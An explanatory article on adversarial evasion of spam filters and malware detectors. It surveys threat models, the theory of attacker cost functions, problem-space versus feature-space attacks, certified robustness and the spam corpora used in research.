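# How realistic are simulated attacks on spam filters and malware detectors?

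## Spam filters, malware detectors and the meaning of a realistic attack

A spam filter sorts incoming email into wanted and unwanted messages. A malware detector sorts files, such as programs and documents, into harmful and harmless ones. Both are classifiers, programs that assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Engineers build many of them by machine learning, in which an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the classifier until its output matches the labels on many old emails or files as closely as possible.

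People who send spam and malware change it to avoid detection. To test beforehand how well a classifier will withstand these changes, researchers create simulated attacks and count how many get through. How much researchers can learn from them about real spammers and malware authors depends on how realistic the attacks are, and calling an attack "realistic" can mean several different things.

### From an email to a verdict

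A classifier works on numbers, so an email must first be converted into a list of numbers, called its feature vector. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Spambase* (1999), an early public collection, holds 4,601 emails, each stored as 57 numbers. Forty-eight give the percentage of the email's words that match a particular word, such as "order" or "address". Six do the same for single characters, and three describe runs of capital letters. For the ten-word message "Order your free prize now and claim the money today", the value for "order" is 10, because one word in ten matches, and the value for "george" is 0. The vector includes "george" because the wanted mail came from particular people's work and personal folders, where that name was a good sign that a message was not spam. The 57 numbers don't record the sequence of the words, the sender or the destination of any link.

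Programs go through the same treatment on a larger scale. Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025), in *EMBER2024*, turned more than 3.2 million files into vectors of up to 2,568 numbers. These record the file's size, how often each byte value occurs, the layout of the program's sections, the details of any digital signature and any warnings raised when software tries to parse the file. These are all static features, meaning software can compute them without running the file. Park and Yener (2020), in *A survey on practical adversarial examples for malware classifiers*, also describe dynamic features, which analysts collect by running the file in a sealed test environment and recording its requests to the operating system, its network traffic and the files it creates or deletes.

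The classifier computes a score from the vector and compares it with a threshold to reach a verdict. The open-source filter SpamAssassin does this by simple addition. Apache SpamAssassin's *Adjusting Rule Scores* explains that the program checks an email against a set of rules, adds up the scores of the rules that match, and declares the email spam if the total reaches the threshold. The default threshold was still 5.0 in Apache SpamAssassin's manual for version 4.0.2. The documentation calls this setting "quite aggressive" and advises internet providers to use a threshold such as 8.0 or 10.0. The same email, scoring 6 under the same rules, can therefore be spam on one server and ordinary mail on another.

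Large providers chain several classifiers. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages in Gmail's handling of attachments. A fast scan looks for signatures of known malware, a second stage identifies the file type, and a specialised scanner for that type does the computationally intensive analysis. Researchers often test only one stage of such a chain, although a malware sender cares only about the outcome of the whole chain.

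### Counting errors

The true positive rate is the share of malicious inputs that the classifier flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging raises both, so either figure alone means little. On Spambase, typical classifiers get about 7% of emails wrong. Allowing no false positives lets 20 to 25% of the spam through, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository. Joyce and colleagues report a true positive rate of 94.48% at a false positive rate of 1% for their malware classifier.

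Two further measures summarize performance across all thresholds. The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at each threshold. The area under it, the ROC AUC, equals the chance that a randomly chosen malicious input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The precision-recall AUC is the area under a curve that plots precision (the share of flagged inputs that are malicious) against recall, another name for the true positive rate.

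ROC AUC and precision-recall AUC can differ widely when malware is rare. The EMBER2024 test set has 303,000 malicious and 303,000 harmless files. At a false positive rate of 1%, that means about 3,030 false alarms and about 286,000 correct ones, a precision of 99%. Joyce and colleagues also collected a "challenge set" of 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product on the scanning service VirusTotal detected at first, and mixed them with the same harmless files. With 3,030 false alarms on this mixture, even a detector that caught every malicious file would have a precision of only 68%. Their classifier's ROC AUC fell from above 0.99 on the ordinary test set to 0.9542, which still looks excellent, while its precision-recall AUC fell from 0.9971 to 0.5722. They treat the precision-recall figure as the truer measure, which is right for a detector that has to work among mostly harmless files.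 But part of the drop comes from the changed mixture and would have happened with ordinary malware, since random guessing has a precision-recall AUC of about 0.5 on the first mixture and about 0.02 on the second.

The usual measure of an attack is the attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs that get past the classifier, but papers can calculate it in different ways. Suppose a detector misses 20 of 100 malicious programs before anybody alters them, and 60 afterwards, including the original 20. The success rate is 60% of all the programs, or 50% of the 80 that the detector used to catch. If 15 of the 40 newly missed programs no longer run, only 25 of those 80 both work and get past the detector, and the rate is 31%. A success rate for malware is therefore hard to interpret without the functional rate, which is the share of altered malicious programs that still do what the originals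 did.

What counts as evading detection also matters. Nasr and colleagues fooled Gmail's file-type classifier in 90% of cases by changing 13 bytes. A misclassified file goes to the wrong scanner, which makes it more likely to escape detection but doesn't guarantee it. They separately showed, as a proof of concept, that they could evade the entire pipeline.

### Threat models

Here, "simulated attack" always means an evasion attack, which changes a malicious input so that an already trained classifier judges it harmless. The term excludes poisoning attacks, which tamper with the training data or the model itself.

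Every simulated attack rests on a threat model, which is the set of stated assumptions about the attacker's goal, knowledge, abilities and costs. Knowledge gets the most attention. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and internal design. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing of this but may be able to submit queries, which means sending inputs and observing the verdicts. A gray-box attacker falls in between. Some systems answer a query with a numerical score, which lets the attacker tell whether a change helped a little, while others return only the final label. According to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

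The other main difference between attacks is what the attacker changes. A feature-space attack changes the feature vector directly, while a problem-space attack changes the real email, web page or program. If z is an email and φ(z) = x is its feature vector, the feature-space attacker looks for a change δ such that the classifier labels x + δ harmless. Somebody still has to find an email with that vector, and there may be none. For example, no email can have a Spambase vector in which the longest run of capitals is 12 letters but the total number of capitals is 4. Park and Yener point out that an evasive malware feature vector is no immediate threat by itself, because nobody can run it.

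Editing the real object creates a different problem, because one change can alter features the attacker didn't mean to change. Adding the word "George" to the prize message brings it to eleven words, which raises the value for "george" from 0 to 9.1 but also lowers the value for "order" from 10 to 9.1. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, call such unintended changes side-effect features and write the result as x + δ + η, where η represents the side effects. η is easy to work out for an email but generally infeasible to compute in advance for a program, where one inserted function call may bring in parameters and whole libraries. These side effects can raise or lower the program's score.

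Some studies run both kinds of attack on the same detectors. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) pairs a white-box attack on the feature vector with a black-box attack that rewrites Windows programs within the rules of their file format. The paper calls the attack on real programs the realistic one. That label is fair, but the attacks differ both in what the attacker knows and in what is altered, and it is unclear from the label which difference makes the second attack realistic.

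### Four questions in one word

Researchers have no agreed way of taking "realistic" apart. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025), a study of attacks on image classifiers, notes that a systematic framework for defining attack realism "remains absent". For spam and malware, four questions cover most of what people mean:

1. Feasibility: could the altered email or program exist, and would it still do its job?
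2. Access: would an attacker have the knowledge and access that the test assumes?
3. Cost: would the attack be worth its price, given the other ways of reaching the same end?
4. Behaviour: do attackers in fact do this?

The sections below use these four questions, under these names, for each kind of evidence.

Feasibility is the most technical of them. Pierazzi and colleagues break it down into conditions that an attack's designer should state: which changes are available, what the altered object must still do, whether it would look plausible to a person inspecting it, and whether it survives routine clean-up such as the removal of unused code. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so researchers run the same tests on both and compare the results.

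How unrealistic an unconstrained feature-space attack is depends on the domain. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) defends such attacks for phishing pages, since the attacker builds the page and picks its address, but concedes that in network traffic some features are fixed by others. Even an attacker who controls every feature of a phishing page cannot always change one without changing another, which weakens the defence. Adding a subdomain to a web address, for example, also makes the address longer. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026), on intrusion detection in industrial networks, found that traffic altered by unconstrained baseline attacks broke the basic arithmetic that real packets must obey roughly 44% to 67% of the time.

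NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical and justifies white-box tests as a check against the worst case. But white-box access can be realistic too, as it was for Nasr and colleagues, because Google had published the file-type classifier that Gmail used, with the same parameters. Black-box tests can also assume too much access. *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS* (2025) criticizes many black-box attacks on network intrusion detectors for allowing unrestricted queries. Carlini, then a security researcher at Google, said in the talk *Adversarial attacks that matter* that an outsider attacking a malware detector would have almost no query access and would know neither the features nor the model.

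An attack should be measured by the effort it takes the attacker, and the size of a change is a poor measure of that effort. Much research on images requires changes to be too small to notice. Nasr and colleagues point out that nobody judges malware by eye, so a file with 1,000 changed bytes is as useful to its sender as one with ten, provided it still does harm. They count bytes anyway, as a rough measure of how fragile the classifier is. Realism also depends on whether the attacker has easier options. Many studies consider attacks in which subtle marks on a stop sign fool a self-driving car, but in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) observe that an attacker could just knock the sign over.

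Experiments on a classifier cannot show whether attackers actually use a method. If attackers are seen using one, somebody had the access it requires and thought it worth the trouble, so an observed attack is usually realistic in other respects too. But an attack can be realistic in those other respects without anyone using it. NIST describes how researchers evaded the email protection system of the security company Proofpoint by training a copy of its model and studying the copy. The target was a commercial product and the researchers had only the access an outsider could get, yet NIST records no resulting attack in the wild. That absence is weak evidence about what attackers will do next year, but there is a standing suspicion that they mostly get by with simpler methods, as Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) state in the title of *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*.

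The prize message shows how the answers can differ. Suppose a company trains a filter on its own staff's mail, and the filter learns to treat the name of an internal project, "Larkspur", as a strong sign of wanted mail. The message scores 6 against a threshold of 5. A researcher with access to the filter's weights adds the word "Larkspur", the score drops to 4, and the message lands in the inbox. The attack is feasible because the email exists and still contains its offer. But almost nobody has the access it requires, since an outside spammer cannot see the weights and has never heard of the project. A former employee would know the name, so the answer on access depends on the threat model. The attack takes little effort for someone who wants to defraud this one company but far too much for a bulk sender, who would need a different word for every organisation on the list. Finding out whether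 anybody does this would require real mail.

A sender can replace a letter in "order" with a look-alike from another alphabet. People can still read the message, and the change requires no inside knowledge and costs almost nothing. SecurityWeek reports that senders use look-alike letters, invisible characters and keyword stuffing to get past Google's text classifiers. This attack is therefore realistic in all four senses, but it may still fail. After Google (2023) replaced the component that turns text into numbers in Gmail's spam classifier, the spam detection rate rose by 38%.

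## Theory of the simulated attacker

Before researchers can simulate an attack, they have to decide what the attacker wants and what the attacker will give up to get it. Most of the theory puts both into one formula. Let x be the feature vector of the message that a spammer would send if there were no filter, and let c(x, x′) be what it costs the spammer to send x′ instead. The attacker then solves this problem:

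minimise c(x, x′), subject to the classifier labelling x′ benign.

The attacker's cost includes money, but much of it is lost effectiveness, since a message that no longer mentions the product gets through more easily but sells less. Such models differ in how they define c, which x′ they let the attacker choose, and how much the attacker knows about the classifier.

### A filter with four words

A toy spam filter shows how much depends on c. The filter adds 2.0 to a message's score for the word "free" and 1.5 for "winner", and subtracts 1.2 for "meeting" and 0.9 for "attached". It also subtracts a constant 1.0, called the bias, from every message. It classifies messages that score above 0 as spam. The spammer's preferred message contains "free" and "winner", so it scores 2.0 + 1.5 − 1.0 = 2.5.

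Suppose that each changed word costs 1. No single change gets the message through, since even the most effective one, deleting "free", leaves a score of 0.5. Some pairs of changes work and some don't:

| Change | New score | Verdict | Cost in changed words | Cost if misspelling costs nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add "meeting" and "attached" | 0.4 | spam | 2 | 2 |
| Delete "winner", add "attached" | 0.1 | spam | 2 | 2 |
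| Delete "winner", add "meeting" | −0.2 | passes | 2 | 2 |
| Delete "free", add "attached" | −0.4 | passes | 2 | 2 |
| Delete "free", add "meeting" | −0.7 | passes | 2 | 2 |
| Delete both words | −1.0 | passes | 2 | 2 |
| Misspell both words | −1.0 | passes | 2 | 0 |

Five attacks pass the filter, all at a cost of 2, so a spammer who only counts changed words has no reason to prefer any of them. A real spammer would have a preference, because the attacks preserve different amounts of the offer. Deleting both words removes the offer, and swapping "winner" for "meeting" leaves half of it in an odd sentence, while "Fr3e" and "w1nner" keep all of it readable. If misspelling has a cost of 0, as in the last column, it has the lowest cost of the five. The researcher's choice of cost function therefore determines which attack the simulated spammer uses.

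The filter has no entry for "fr3e" or "w1nner", so misspelling "free" and "winner" this way produces the same feature vector as deleting them, four zeros. A cost function computed only from the filter's features therefore cannot distinguish the readable message from the empty one. To distinguish them, the cost function has to use the message itself or a longer list of words than the filter uses.

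### An attacker who knows the weights

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. The spammer receives a penalty for each change to a feature and a reward for each spam that gets through. The spammer looks for the disguise with the smallest total penalty and uses it only if that penalty is less than the reward. Otherwise, the spammer sends the original message unchanged.

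Their filter was naive Bayes, which works like the toy filter. It weights each word by how much more often the word occurs in spam than in wanted mail, and adds up the weights. Finding the best disguise is a version of the knapsack problem. Each change carries a penalty and lowers the score by some amount, and the spammer needs a certain total reduction for the smallest total penalty. The exact problem is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly, but a close approximation can be computed quickly once the weights are rounded.

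With the reward set at 20, Dalvi and colleagues tested three simulated spammers, each of which incurred a penalty for changing a message. The first could only add words, at a penalty of 1 per word. The second also added words, but its penalty was 0.1 per character. The third could only replace words with synonyms from WordNet, an electronic dictionary, at a penalty of 1 per word. The test data were Ling-Spam, a collection of mail from a linguistics mailing list with 481 spam messages. When a wrongly blocked email counted ten times as much as a missed spam, the ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages before any attack. It missed all 481 when the spammer added words with a per-word penalty, 477 with a per-character penalty, and 408 when the spammer used synonyms.

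They also built a filter that estimates how likely each incoming message is to be a disguised version of another spam message. It missed 93 messages when the spammer added words, 94 when the spammer's changes were counted by the character, and 164 when the spammer used synonyms. The defence therefore repaired all the damage in the first two cases, but with synonyms the spammer still got 70 more messages through than with no attack. Anyone who had tested only the word-adding spammer would have thought the problem was solved. The toy filter is a more extreme case, because a spammer who can only add words can't get the preferred message past it at all.

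To anticipate the spammer, the filter needs the spammer's parameters, such as how much the spammer loses by each change to a message. Dalvi and colleagues assumed that each side has the other's parameters, but conceded that this is unlikely in practice. Their spammer also knows every weight in the filter but doesn't know that the filter has started to anticipate attacks, which is an odd combination. When they ran the word-adding game for many rounds, it never settled. The spammer takes words that look innocent in one round and adds them to the next round's spam, so the retrained filter counts them against a message. The spammer then drops them, and they start to look innocent again.

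### Learning the filter by queries

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped the assumption that the spammer knows the filter's weights. Their attacker starts with one spam message, one legitimate message and a cost function, and can query the filter. They asked how close this attacker can get to the lowest-cost disguise if the number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of features.

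They proved that, for weighted-sum filters with yes-or-no features, such as the toy filter, an attacker can always find a version of the spam that passes with at most twice the minimum number of changed words. The method starts from a legitimate message and makes it more like the spam, one word at a time, keeping each change that the filter lets through. Suppose the legitimate message contains "meeting" and "attached", and the spam contains "free" and "winner". Adding "free" gives a score of −1.1, which passes, so the attacker keeps it. Adding "winner" raises the score to 0.4, which the filter blocks, so the attacker takes it out. Removing "meeting" gives 0.1, also blocked, so the attacker puts it back. Removing "attached" gives −0.2, which passes. After four queries, the attacker has a message with "free" and "meeting", two changes away from the spam, without having learned any of the filter's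 weights.

The method then tries to replace any two of the remaining changes with a single different one. In the toy case no single change works, so the method stops, and its disguise happens to use the minimum number of changes. The replacement step guarantees that the final disguise has at most twice the minimum number of changes. If some disguise needed fewer than half as many, at least one of its changes would lower the score more than the two weakest changes in the current disguise combined, and the replacement step would have found that change.

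When features can instead take any value, the lowest-cost attack changes only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost, by as much as necessary. Lowd and Meek proved that an attacker can approximate this attack to any desired accuracy with polynomially many queries. The attack would be a strange way to send spam, since it would amount to repeating one innocent word until the message passed. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* extends the guarantee from weighted sums to the wider family of classifiers whose malicious or benign region is convex (a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it). The attacker doesn't have to reconstruct the boundary between the regions to find a near-optimal attack.

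A polynomial number of queries can still be large. Lowd and Meek trained two filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages that volunteers had labelled, and let the attacker change any of 23,000 dictionary words. The median attack on a naive Bayes filter changed 23 words and took 261,000 queries. On a maximum entropy filter, which also adds up weights but learns them differently, it changed 10 words and took 119,000 queries. The cost of the disguise was within 17% of the minimum more than half the time and never more than 50% above it. But each attack disguised only one message, and the cost function didn't include the queries. The figures also exclude the 16.3% of naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of maximum entropy runs in which the attacker never found a usable starting point.

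The same two researchers gave the spammer a more practical aim in another paper from 2005. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, had the spammer look for a list of innocent words that would help many messages, even if it wasn't the best disguise for any of them. They counted how many such "good words" it takes to get half of the currently blocked spam through:

| Attack | Naive Bayes: words | Naive Bayes: queries | Maximum entropy: words | Maximum entropy: queries |
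|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess from public texts | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| Take the first good words found | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Search for the best good words | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

The guessing spammer chose words that are common in ordinary English and rare in spam. Picking words at random from a dictionary made messages look more like spam, because so much spam already contained random words.

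Whether 62,000 queries are worthwhile depends on the size of the spam campaign. Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 query emails reasonable for a spammer who wants to get 10 million messages past a filter, but even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. A cost function for single messages can't represent this, because the spammer compiles the word list once and uses it many times.

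Adversarial hardening worked well in preliminary tests. Both filters, once retrained on attacked messages, blocked about as much spam as before the attack, and often slightly more. This result is reassuring only to the extent that engineers can retrain a filter faster than spammers can find new words, an assumption the paper states openly.

### Writing the assumptions down

By the early 2010s many researchers had simulated attacks on classifiers, mostly with methods devised for a single application. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2014) proposed a common procedure. The classifier's designer first writes down a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, knowledge (of the training data, the features, the type of algorithm, its parameters and any feedback) and capability (which inputs and features the attacker can change, and by how much).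 The designer then works out the best attack under those assumptions and tests the classifier on it.

In a what-if analysis, the designer of a filter asks what would happen if a particular kind of attacker targeted it, because nobody can predict which attacks the filter will face. The answer holds only for that kind of attacker.

In their spam example, the attacker pushes the score as low as possible with at most n word changes, instead of looking for the fewest changes that get past the filter. If the filter adds up word weights, the attacker can do this easily by going through the words from the largest weight to the smallest, removing words that count towards spam and adding words that count against it. On the toy filter with n = 2, this attacker deletes or misspells "free" and "winner" and reaches a score of −1.0. It never produces the disguises that keep one of those two words, although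 they also pass with two changes. With n = 4 the attacker continues to −3.1, even though the message already passes after two changes. So researchers who agree on how to count changes may still simulate different attacks, depending on whether they minimise the number of changes or the score.

The allowance makes it easy to plot how a filter's performance falls as attacks get stronger. Biggio and colleagues trained eight filters on 10,000 emails from TREC 2007, a public collection, and tested them on the next 10,000. The eight performed almost equally well on unaltered mail. Their performance differed under attack, and all the spam got through once the attacker could change between 30 and 50 words, depending on the filter. A logistic regression filter (another weighted sum) with 20,000 features resisted the attack best. These results can help a designer choose between filters that look equally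 good without an attack.

The simulated attack is much less useful as a forecast. The simulated spammer knew every weight in the filter, and Biggio and colleagues point out that the attack can be run on the feature vectors without editing any email. Under their procedure, designers should respect links between features and keep malicious inputs working. In the spam example, however, the attacker can add or obscure any word, and it remains unclear whether a message with 40 changed words would still generate sales.

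### When one word can replace another

Most early models used some version of the cost in Lowd and Meek's theory, a weighted count of differences:

c(x, x′) = Σ aᵢ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|,

where aᵢ is the importance of feature i to the attacker. If all the aᵢ equal 1 and the features are yes-or-no, this is the number of changed words.

Li and Vorobeychik (2014) argued in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* that such a count misses spammers' most obvious tactic, replacing a word with another that serves the same purpose. They gave each feature a class of acceptable substitutes, such as synonyms or spellings that differ by a few letters. Their cost function compares the original word with its substitute. If "fr3e" replaces "free", the message still contains a member of the class, and the formula, read literally, gives a cost of zero. The cost is the full aᵢ if "free" is removed without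 a substitute. The last column of the toy table uses this rule.

On Enron's company email, attacks had much lower costs under this cost function, and the difference increased as the classes grew. Li and Vorobeychik's spammer has a limited cost budget. If it finds no disguise within that budget, it sends the original message, which the filter probably catches. Setting the cost of substitutions too high therefore makes a filter look safer than it is. Their spammer also has a query budget, set at 5 or 10 queries in their main comparison. In Lowd and Meek's experiment, the median attack on naive Bayes took 261,000 queries, yet both papers present their attacker as a model of a spammer.

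Substitution also changes how a filter's features should be chosen. Engineers usually discard features that add little accuracy, which keeps a classifier from fitting chance patterns in its training data. Li and Vorobeychik found that the best number of features was typically higher under attack than without one, because spammers can replace the words a filter checks with words it has discarded. Their simplest remedy was to merge each class of interchangeable words into one feature. If the toy filter treats "free" and "fr3e" as one word, and likewise "winner" and "w1nner", misspelling leaves the score at 2.5 and the spammer has to delete words or use "meeting" instead. Merging often beat rival defences on the Enron mail but did relatively poorly on Ling-Spam. A more elaborate method, which computes the attackers' best responses during training, did better on all three of their datasets.

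The classes are an assumption too, and a fairly rough one. In their main experiments, Li and Vorobeychik built them by allowing changes of up to two letters. A rule that looks only at letters would accept "wish" as a substitute for "cash". A cost of zero is also too low, since some readers will distrust a message that offers "fr3e" money. The substitution-aware cost reflects a spammer's interests better than a plain count does, but no one derived it from spammers' behaviour.

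### From feature vectors back to real programs

In all these models, the attacker searches for a feature vector, but a spammer or malware author needs an email or a program. Turning the vector back into an email is easy for the toy filter, because anybody can write an email that contains "meeting". Turning a vector into software is hard because, as Pierazzi and colleagues explain, the mapping φ from objects to feature vectors generally has no inverse. Some vectors correspond to no object, and others correspond to many. The misspelled message and the empty one, for example, share a vector.

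This difficulty mostly doesn't arise in attacks on image classifiers, because an attacker can compute how the score responds to each pixel and change the pixels accordingly. With software, φ typically isn't differentiable either, so the attacker can't use the same kind of calculation to translate a desired change in the features into a change in the program.

The attacker therefore has to work on the program itself. In Pierazzi and colleagues' formalism, a transformation T turns an object z into another object T(z), and the attacker looks for a sequence of transformations that makes the classifier's score for φ(T(z)) as benign as possible. The search has to respect the four feasibility conditions named earlier. It can use only available transformations, which are those the attacker can make automatically and may include adding code but not removing any. The altered program must preserve semantics,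 meaning that it still does its job, and it must be plausible, which usually takes human judges to check. It must also be robust to preprocessing, which means that a clean-up step A leaves it unchanged: A(T(z)) = T(z).

Pierazzi and colleagues used these conditions to find flaws in published attacks on Android malware detectors. One attack only added entries to an app's manifest, the file that declares its permissions and components. The app still worked, but a defender could remove the additions by looking for permissions the code never uses. Another attack left traces that simple checks could find without machine learning. In a third, the changes may have altered what the apps did, which would explain why so many failed to run.

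A small example shows what goes wrong when an attack ignores such constraints. Suppose a malware detector records how many network connections a program makes, the average number of bytes per connection, and the total number of bytes. In real traffic, the total always equals the number of connections times the average. The detector's score is the total in thousands of bytes, minus 0.3 for each connection, minus 1, and a score above 0 means malware. A program that steals a 5,000-byte file over 10 connections of 500 bytes scores 5 − 3 − 1 = 1, so the detector flags it.

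A feature-space attack can lower the total to 3,900 bytes and leave the other two features unchanged. The score drops to −0.1 and the attack counts as a success, but no traffic can have 10 connections, 500 bytes per connection and 3,900 bytes in total. One way to repair the vector is to make fewer connections. Removing a connection lowers the score by 0.5 because the program sends 500 fewer bytes, but it also raises the score by 0.3 through the connection count, a side-effect feature, so the score doesn't reach 0 until only 5 connections are left. At that point the program sends only half the file and fails at its job. If it must send all 5,000 bytes, it has to make more connections instead. With 20 connections of 250 bytes, the score is 5 − 6 − 1 = −2. The feature-space attack suggested sending fewer bytes, but the detector's weakness is that a program can evade it by spreading the same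 bytes over more connections.

Pierazzi and colleagues distinguish two main ways of searching for a workable transformation. In a problem-driven search, the attacker mutates the program, checks how the verdict or score changes, and learns which mutations help. In a gradient-driven search, the attacker first works out which features should change, then looks for transformations that roughly produce those changes. Both are the basis of software that builds altered malware for laboratory tests.

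### What a worst case guarantees

Feature-space attacks are useful even when they produce feature vectors that no real program could have. Suppose F is the set of feature vectors that working variants of a program can have, and S is the set that a feature-space attack searches. If S contains all of F, and the classifier labels everything in S malicious, then it also labels every working variant malicious, and this can be established without building any of them. Pierazzi and colleagues prove the corresponding theorem that a problem-space attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists under constraints broad enough to allow for it. However, a successful feature-space attack guarantees a real one only if the attacker also has transformations that can produce any permitted change of the features, which is often true for images and rarely for software.

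S must contain F for this to work, and it often doesn't. A test that changes the total number of bytes by up to 2,000 and leaves the other features alone is too strict because it includes plenty of impossible traffic, and too lenient because it excludes the 20 small connections that a real attacker could use. The classifier must also resist everything in S, a condition that is easy to overlook. If one attack algorithm fails to find a successful attack in S, that doesn't show that none exists.

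Certified robustness deals with the second condition by replacing the search with a proof, often that no change below a certain size can alter the verdict. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, argue that this guarantee is unsuitable for malware, because a malware author can change as much as necessary provided the program still works. They limit the kinds of change instead of the amount, reasoning that it is easy to add things to a finished program, such as sections or function calls, but hard to remove them without the source code.

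Let M be the set of transformations available to the attacker. Gimenez and colleagues choose features that no transformation in M can decrease, and a classifier whose score never goes down when a feature goes up. The features and the classifier are both called monotonic. If the detector flags a program, it also flags any variant made with M, because the variant's features, and therefore its score, are at least as high. This holds however many changes the attacker makes.

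The proof doesn't work with common features such as percentages, because adding something new lowers the share of everything else, just as adding "George" to the prize message lowered the value for "order". Gimenez and colleagues make the same objection to the byte histograms in the widely used EMBER features. They selected 40 features by hand, including the number of sections in the file and the number of functions it imports, whereas EMBER has thousands.

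Robustness of this kind can reduce accuracy. To make the toy filter safe against added words, its designer has to remove the negative weights for "meeting" and "attached". Consider a colleague's email that mentions a free afternoon, a meeting and an attached agenda. The original filter scores it 2.0 − 1.2 − 0.9 − 1.0 = −1.1 and delivers it. The monotonic version scores it 2.0 − 1.0 = 1.0 and blocks it. Retraining the other weights would recover some of the lost accuracy, but the filter can no longer use any evidence that a message is innocent. Whether this precaution is sensible or needlessly strict depends on how many spammers would have added the words. An earlier monotonic malware detector was robust but lost significant detection performance as a result, according to Gimenez and colleagues.

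Gimenez and colleagues also prove a converse, that any robust detector can be rewritten as a monotonic one after suitable processing of its features. Suppose attackers can swap one Windows function, CreateFile, for a near-equivalent, CreateFileEx. The count of each function can go down, but the sum of the two counts stays the same, so a detector should use the sum. Li and Vorobeychik's merging of "free" and "fr3e" is the same idea. A system called ERDALT learns such combinations from examples of attacks. It is provably robust only if its training covers how every transformation available to the attacker changes the features, so Gimenez and colleagues call it empirically robust rather than certified.

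Even the full certificate is a proof only about M. Using the 40 features assumes that the attacker lacks the source code, as a criminal who rents malware from its developer would. The developer can remove an imported function, which lowers a feature that must stay fixed for the proof to hold. Similarly, the filter without negative weights in the toy example is safe from added words but as vulnerable to misspelling as before.

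### When a search finds nothing

Problem-space attacks have the opposite weakness. Each success is a real program, but a failure is hard to interpret. *Phantomware* (Rullo, 2026) explains that a malicious program may have no working variant that the detector labels benign, in which case no attack can succeed. Even if such a variant exists, no fixed number of attempts is enough to find one for every program, detector and attack method.

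The argument concerns the worst case. A detector that flags every file leaves no evasive variants, and one that misses a single variant out of billions can defeat almost any search. Lowd and Meek had used a similar case to show the limits of learning by queries. If a classifier passes only two messages and the attacker already has one, finding the other takes luck or an exponentially long search. Neither result shows how often real detectors behave like this.

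Suppose an attack fails on 30 of 100 malicious programs. Some of the 30 may have no evasive variant, while for others the search may have stopped too early or lacked the right transformation. The failure rate counts all these cases together. Let F be the set of feature vectors of every variant an attacker could make from a given program. A proof that the classifier resists every vector in a set containing F would show that the program has no evasive variant, but few detectors allow such a proof.

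Rullo wanted evasive variants as training data but gave up on using real files because of the uncertainty. Phantomware instead generates points directly in a detector's internal feature space, and it can always produce as many as the user wants because no file has to run. This is reasonable for training a detector, but the points are not evidence of what a malware author could build.

### Where the costs come from

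None of the cost functions in these models came from watching attackers. Dalvi and colleagues set the reward at 20 and the cost per character at 0.1. Lowd and Meek say they chose their class of cost functions because it "is easy to analyze but still captures interesting adversarial problems". Those are fair reasons for a first theory, and the theorems are true, but how well they apply to any particular spammer is unknown.

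The preferred message x is also uncertain. Li and Vorobeychik treat each spam in their data as the message its sender would ideally have sent. But spammers were already disguising their messages when researchers collected these datasets, so a stored spam may well be an x′ that already contains misspellings and good words. In that case, a simulation that starts from it measures the cost of disguising the message a second time.

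Observed attacks reveal only a little about the attacker's costs. If a spammer misspells "free" and "winner", misspelling was the least costly option only if the spammer knew about the alternatives and chose well. Biggio and colleagues assume a rational attacker, while Dalvi and colleagues expect real ones to act suboptimally much of the time. A spammer for whom adding "meeting" would cost less, but who has never thought of it, sends the same email as one for whom misspelling costs less. Experiments with human participants can distinguish the two cases because the experimenter sets the costs, but participants may not behave as real spammers do.

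The limits on the search are no better known than the prices. A malware author may have the source code or only the finished program, and a spammer may be able to make five queries or a hundred thousand. Each model also compares only altered versions of a message. A spammer's cheapest attack may be to send the same offer by text message instead of email, and none of these models includes that option among its x′.

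## What spam datasets record

Most research on spam filters relies on a few public collections of old email, called corpora, in which each message is labelled as spam or legitimate. Real spammers wrote the spam, so these corpora contain evidence about their behaviour that no invented cost function can provide. Spam is easy to collect, but hardly anyone will publish their own legitimate mail. The makers of each corpus got around this problem differently, and many of the faults in the data come from their workarounds.

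### Where the mail came from

Spambase contains word frequencies instead of emails. This protects the people who wrote the emails, but Fawcett (2003), in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, objects that other researchers can't easily try different features. Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues (2000), in *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*, used Ling-Spam, whose legitimate messages were already public because they came from a moderated mailing list for linguists. The Apache SpamAssassin corpus (2002) includes full headers, the lines at the top of an email that record its sender, route and date. Its legitimate mail comes from public forums, newsletters and people who knew the maintainer might publish what they wrote.

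A much larger supply of email appeared when a US energy regulator investigating Enron released the email folders of 150 employees. In *Spam Filtering with Naive Bayes*, Metsis, Androutsopoulos and Paliouras (2006) combined the mail of particular Enron employees with newer spam to make the Enron-Spam dataset. According to TU Wien's *Spam Mails Dataset*, the Enron mail came from six employees and the spam from the SpamAssassin corpus, two other archives and the researchers themselves.

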